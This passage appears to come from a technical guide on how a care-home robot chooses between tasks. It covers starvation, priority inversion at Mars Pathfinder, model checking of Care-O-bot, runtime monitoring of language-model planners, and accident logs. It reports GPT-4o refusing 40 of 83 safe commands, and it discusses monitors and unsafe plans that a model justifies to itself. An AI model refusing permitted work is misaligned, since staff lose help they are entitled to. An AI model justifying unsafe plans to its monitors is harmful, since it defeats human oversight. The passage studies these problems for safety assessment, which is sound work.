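Published results can hide the same problem. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested programs that decide whether a robot should accept a command. On 183 commands that were clearly safe or clearly unsafe, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time, and SELP, a planner that checks commands against written constraints, was right 79% of the time. But all of GPT-4o's errors were safe commands that it blocked (40 of 83), which would annoy the staff. SELP blocked only 12 safe commands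 but accepted 26 of the 100 unsafe ones, which could injure someone.

### Starvation

Some faults appear only after hours of work. By Smith's rule, the water scored 1.2 and the walking stick 1.0. Suppose a new request for water arrives every five minutes and takes five minutes to fulfil. Whenever the robot finishes one, the next is waiting and outranks the stick, so the robot never spends the two minutes needed to pick the stick up, a fault called starvation. At the rate of tripping assumed earlier, the chance of at least one fall in eight hours is 62%.

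The usual fix is ageing, which raises a task's score the longer it waits, like the credit suggested earlier for people who compete for the robot. If the stick's score rises by 0.03 a minute, it reaches 1.15 after five minutes, which is still too low. After ten minutes it reaches 1.3, and the robot picks up the stick before fetching the next glass. The chance of a fall by the time the robot has finished is about 2%.

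Ageing spreads delay across tasks but doesn't give the robot more time to do them. The robot in this example has no spare time, so every later glass arrives two minutes late until there is a gap in the requests. If requests arrived every four minutes, the queue would keep growing whatever rule the robot used to choose tasks, and the home would need a second robot or fewer errands.

If a task's score grew by a full point for every minute it waited, waiting time would soon outweigh everything else, and the robot would serve requests almost in order of arrival. To test for starvation, the assessor can keep sending the robot important errands for a few hours while less important ones wait, and record the longest and average wait for each kind of task.

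### Priority inversion and the Mars Pathfinder resets

A task with the highest priority can also wait too long if a less important task holds something it needs. Engineers call this priority inversion. The best-known case happened on NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft, which landed on Mars on 4 July 1997. *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997) reports that total system resets began a few days later, soon after the spacecraft started gathering weather data. Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, explained the cause in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997).

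One computer ran all the spacecraft's tasks. Eight times a second it exchanged data with the instruments. A scheduling task with the highest priority set up each exchange, and a distribution task with the third-highest priority passed on the results. The weather task had a low priority. The resets happened like this:

1. The weather task took a lock on a list that tasks used when exchanging messages.
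2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it had released the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the same lock, so it had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks didn't need the lock and kept running, which stopped the weather task from finishing and releasing it.
5. The scheduling task started, found that the distribution task had missed its deadline, and reset the computer.

Jones reported that each reset lost data. Reeves replied that the data already collected survived, but the rest of the day's activities had to wait until the next day.

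To find the cause, the engineers repeatedly ran the same activities in their laboratory. The software included a tool that recorded the order of events and was already set to stop and print its record when this error occurred. The failure recurred in less than 18 hours. Reeves agrees with Jones that the team could never have found the cause without such tools.

The fix was priority inheritance, in which a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock. This allowed the weather task to finish its few instructions and release the lock. The operating system already had this option, but its supplier had left it off by default to save time. Because one setting controlled every lock of that type, the team analysed and tested the side effects before sending the change to Mars.

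The team had seen the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it, and worked on the landing software first. The team had also tested only up to the highest data rates it expected, and the real rates were higher. An assessor should therefore test the robot under a heavier load than it is expected to face in its busiest hour, and treat a failure as unsolved even if it happened only once.

The care-home robot can have the same problem with its gripper. Suppose it is carrying a newspaper when an escort interrupts the delivery, and then a nurse asks for medicine. The medicine task has the highest priority but can't start because the gripper is full. The escort needs only the wheels, so it continues for 20 minutes, although putting the newspaper down would take 20 seconds. With priority inheritance, putting the newspaper down would get the medicine task's priority. Only that step should inherit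 it, or the robot would deliver the newspaper first. The robot must still wait for a safe point in the escort before putting the newspaper down.

### Proving what the chooser will do

Tests cover only the situations that somebody has tried, whereas model checking, a form of formal verification, covers every situation in a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. A program searches all possible sequences of events in the model for one that breaks a stated requirement. If it finds one, it prints it as a counterexample.

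Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, applied this to Care-O-bot, a home robot with an arm and a tray that works in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Its chooser has 31 behaviours, each with conditions for starting, a fixed priority from 0 to 90, and a mark showing whether a higher-priority behaviour may interrupt it. These are some of them:

| Behaviour | Priority | Interruptible? |
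|---|---|---|
| Answer the doorbell | 70 | No |
| Warn that the fridge door is open | 60 | No |
| Remind the person to take the 5 p.m. medicine | 50 | Yes |
| Go to the kitchen | 40 | Yes |
| Suggest watching television | 30 | Yes |

The researchers translated the rules by hand into the language of the model checker NuSMV. The model tracks the robot's location, tray, lights, speech, selected behaviour and current step. It selects the highest-priority behaviour whose conditions hold. The doorbell, fridge and television can change at any moment, so several behaviours can compete. The model has 130,593 reachable states, and checking each of seven requirements took 6 to 13 seconds.

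| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the robot hasn't given a warning, it eventually will | False | The doorbell may come first |
| Once the robot has selected the warning, it eventually gives it | True | Nothing can interrupt the warning |
| If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False | Something else may come first or interrupt |
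| Once the robot has selected the kitchen trip, it eventually gets there | False | Something may interrupt |
| If the conditions for suggesting television hold, the robot eventually does so | False | Something else may come first or interrupt |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray ends up raised | True | Nothing can interrupt the tray |
| If the fridge warning becomes due during a kitchen trip, the robot drops the trip at the next step, unless the tray is moving | True | The warning has a higher priority |

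All seven results matched the researchers' predictions. A false result doesn't always indicate a fault. For example, in the model, the doorbell can ring endlessly, which no real doorbell does, and somebody may close the fridge door before the robot can give the warning. The designer has to read each counterexample and decide whether it could happen in the building.

Two of these requirements had passed in a different model. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) checked that the robot goes to the kitchen when told, goes to the sofa when told, offers to watch television, and registers at 5 p.m. that a medicine is due. They tried four models of the person's behaviour. The simplest offered six options an hour, another replayed 21 hours of sensor records from someone living in the house, and the most detailed allowed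 133 combinations of overlapping activities. The checker found no errors with any of the four models.

Dixon and colleagues couldn't prove the kitchen and television requirements, or any others from an early version of that work. In that version, the doorbell never rang, only one behaviour could be triggered at a time, and the model left out priorities and interruptions. A proof about a robot that faces one demand at a time gives almost no evidence about how it chooses between demands. An assessor should check which events the model allows to happen together.

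Translating rules by hand is slow and can introduce mistakes. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) automated the translation for Care-O-bot. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) goes further by having the robot run the same formal model that the checker examined, which leaves less room for differences between what is checked and what runs.

### What a proof leaves out

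Webster and colleagues assume "complete sensor accuracy", meaning that the robot always has correct information about the house. A real robot may not detect a fallen person under a blanket, and a proof that it always responds to a detected fall does not protect that person.

A proof also can't show whether the priorities are right. In Care-O-bot's table, the fridge warning ranks above the medicine reminder and can interrupt it. The model checker can prove that the robot obeys this order, but a person has to judge whether the medicine reminder should rank higher.

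The checker also can't find a fault that no requirement covers. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt a drone's behaviour tree from an earlier study by other researchers. They found that the drone could fail to land when its battery was critically low, because a branch with memory resumed its unfinished step and skipped the battery check. The earlier study had missed this because its requirements didn't cover the battery.

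Small differences in how a requirement is worded also matter. Serbinowska and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves at random. It meets the requirement that it can always still reach its goal, because a suitable route always exists, but fails the requirement that it always eventually reaches the goal, because it may fly north and south forever. A dithering robot would also meet the first requirement and fail the second, so the designer needs the second. The second requirement still sets no deadline, so a robot that brought a glass of water a day late would meet it.

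The same tool can check a chooser that contains a small neural network. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone round 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, and checked every combination of position and goal. Neither network ever hit an obstacle. The one with perfect accuracy on its training data always reached the goal if it was reachable, but the one with 99.95% accuracy could get stuck and never arrive. This exhaustive method works because there are only 10,000 combinations, and it would not work for a network that takes camera images, which has far too many possible inputs to list.

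### Monitoring robots driven by language models

Proving that a robot will choose correctly is harder when it plans with a large model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that had applied model checking to realistic plans with hundreds of actions. It also warns against relying on a model to criticise its own plans, because a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it. According to *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a monitor can see only a language model's outputs and a few internal signals, not its full reasoning. Runtime monitoring therefore checks what the robot is about to do, or has just done, against written conditions.

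SafeGate, the system built by Obi and colleagues, combines checks before and during the work. A language model lists the possible hazards of a command, and fixed rules then accept the command, reject it or ask a question. For each command it accepts, the software writes a contract with three kinds of condition. The examples here are for the care-home robot:

- An invariant has to hold throughout, such as staying below 0.3 metres a second with a full glass.
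- A guard has to hold before a particular action, such as nobody holding the handle when the robot drives off.
- An abort condition halts the robot, such as contact between the arm and a person.

Before the robot carries out a plan, the software goes through it step by step, looking for violations. While the robot works, the software checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both before and after. After a violation the robot halts, and the planner can't restart it.

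SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones, but it asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous ones. It also blocked all 30 tasks in a simulated home, but all were hazardous, so a program that refused everything would have done equally well. Obi and colleagues describe their trials on a physical robot only in general terms. With checks only between actions, a violation could last almost three minutes if a three-minute drive counts as one action, so the robot still needs its safety layer.

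The choice of test strongly affects such results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that safeguards by Ravichandran and colleagues cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3%, even under attacks designed to defeat them. But in the test by Obi and colleagues, RoboGuard, also from Ravichandran's group, accepted 39% of unsafe commands. Rules written in advance work well against the hazards they cover, so an assessor should also test hazards the designer hasn't seen.

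A vision-language-action model needs a different monitor, because it produces movements without a written plan. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate from the model's internal signals how much of the task remains, and compare this with the usual pace:

lag = estimated share remaining − (1 − time elapsed ÷ average time of successful runs)

Suppose handing over a glass usually takes 40 seconds. After 30 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If the monitor estimates that 60% remains, the lag is 0.35, and it raises an alarm if that exceeds its limit. On six real tasks, the method gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one in about 78% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is good enough to prompt a call to staff, but not to protect anyone. A resident who is slow to take the glass also causes a lag, and the monitor can't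 detect that a robot is doing the wrong task if it works at the normal pace.

### What the log must hold

When a choice goes wrong, an investigator has to reconstruct what the robot knew at the time. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard recorder for this, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't disturb the robot. The paper suggests saving motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera pictures every ten seconds, and spoken or typed orders as they occur.

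Their draft has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but the field is optional. A robot could meet the standard and leave no record of why it left a resident in a corridor. A two-second interval is also too long for some choices, since the Cruise taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. The care-home robot should record every change of activity when it happens, with enough detail to answer these questions:

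| Investigator's question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What else could the robot have done? | Every activity it compared, and every request the attention filter held back |
| Why did this activity win? | The scores, the readings and estimates behind them, and the rule that decided |
| Was something blocking a better choice? | What the gripper held, which locks were in force, and which tasks were suspended |
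| Was the timing right? | The times of the request, the decision, the safe point and the first movement |
| Did anything override the choice? | Safety-layer commands, stop orders, and who released the robot |
| What did people expect? | What the robot heard and announced |
| Can engineers repeat it? | Software version, priority settings, and any language model's exact input and output |

An explanation that a language model writes after the robot has chosen can't replace the scores and readings, because it may justify the choice without describing what caused it.

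The recorder also has to keep its data long enough. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours and some car recorders only 30 seconds, after which new data replaces the old. If a nurse finds a bruise on Monday that dates from Saturday, even 25 hours of data would not be enough. Staff also need a way to save the log immediately after an incident.

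### From symptom to cause

| What people see | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps turning back between two tasks | Near-equal or noisy scores with too small a margin for switching | Scores at each reversal |
| A minor task never gets done | Starvation | Longest wait, and whether scores grow with waiting |
| An urgent task waits while a lesser one runs | Priority inversion | What each suspended task still holds |
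| The robot ignores a request completely | A high attention threshold or a poor insistence rule | Whether the log shows the request held back |
| It responds to an alarm minutes late | A long step without a safe point, or a branch with memory that skips the check | The longest uninterruptible step |
| It chooses correctly but spills a drink or leaves someone unsteady | A switch outside a safe point | Gripper and handle readings at the switch |
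| It never returns to an interrupted job | A lost or outdated record of the job | The list of suspended tasks |
| It stands still although work is waiting | Two tasks each holding what the other needs, or a safety stop that the chooser doesn't know about | Locks and safety-layer messages |
| It moves again after somebody stops it | A stop order that competes with other goals | Whether only staff can release the stop |
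| It works well in tests but badly at lunchtime | Tests or proofs with one demand at a time | How many demands the tests combined |
| It does exactly what the rules require, and staff object | Wrong priorities | The table of right answers |
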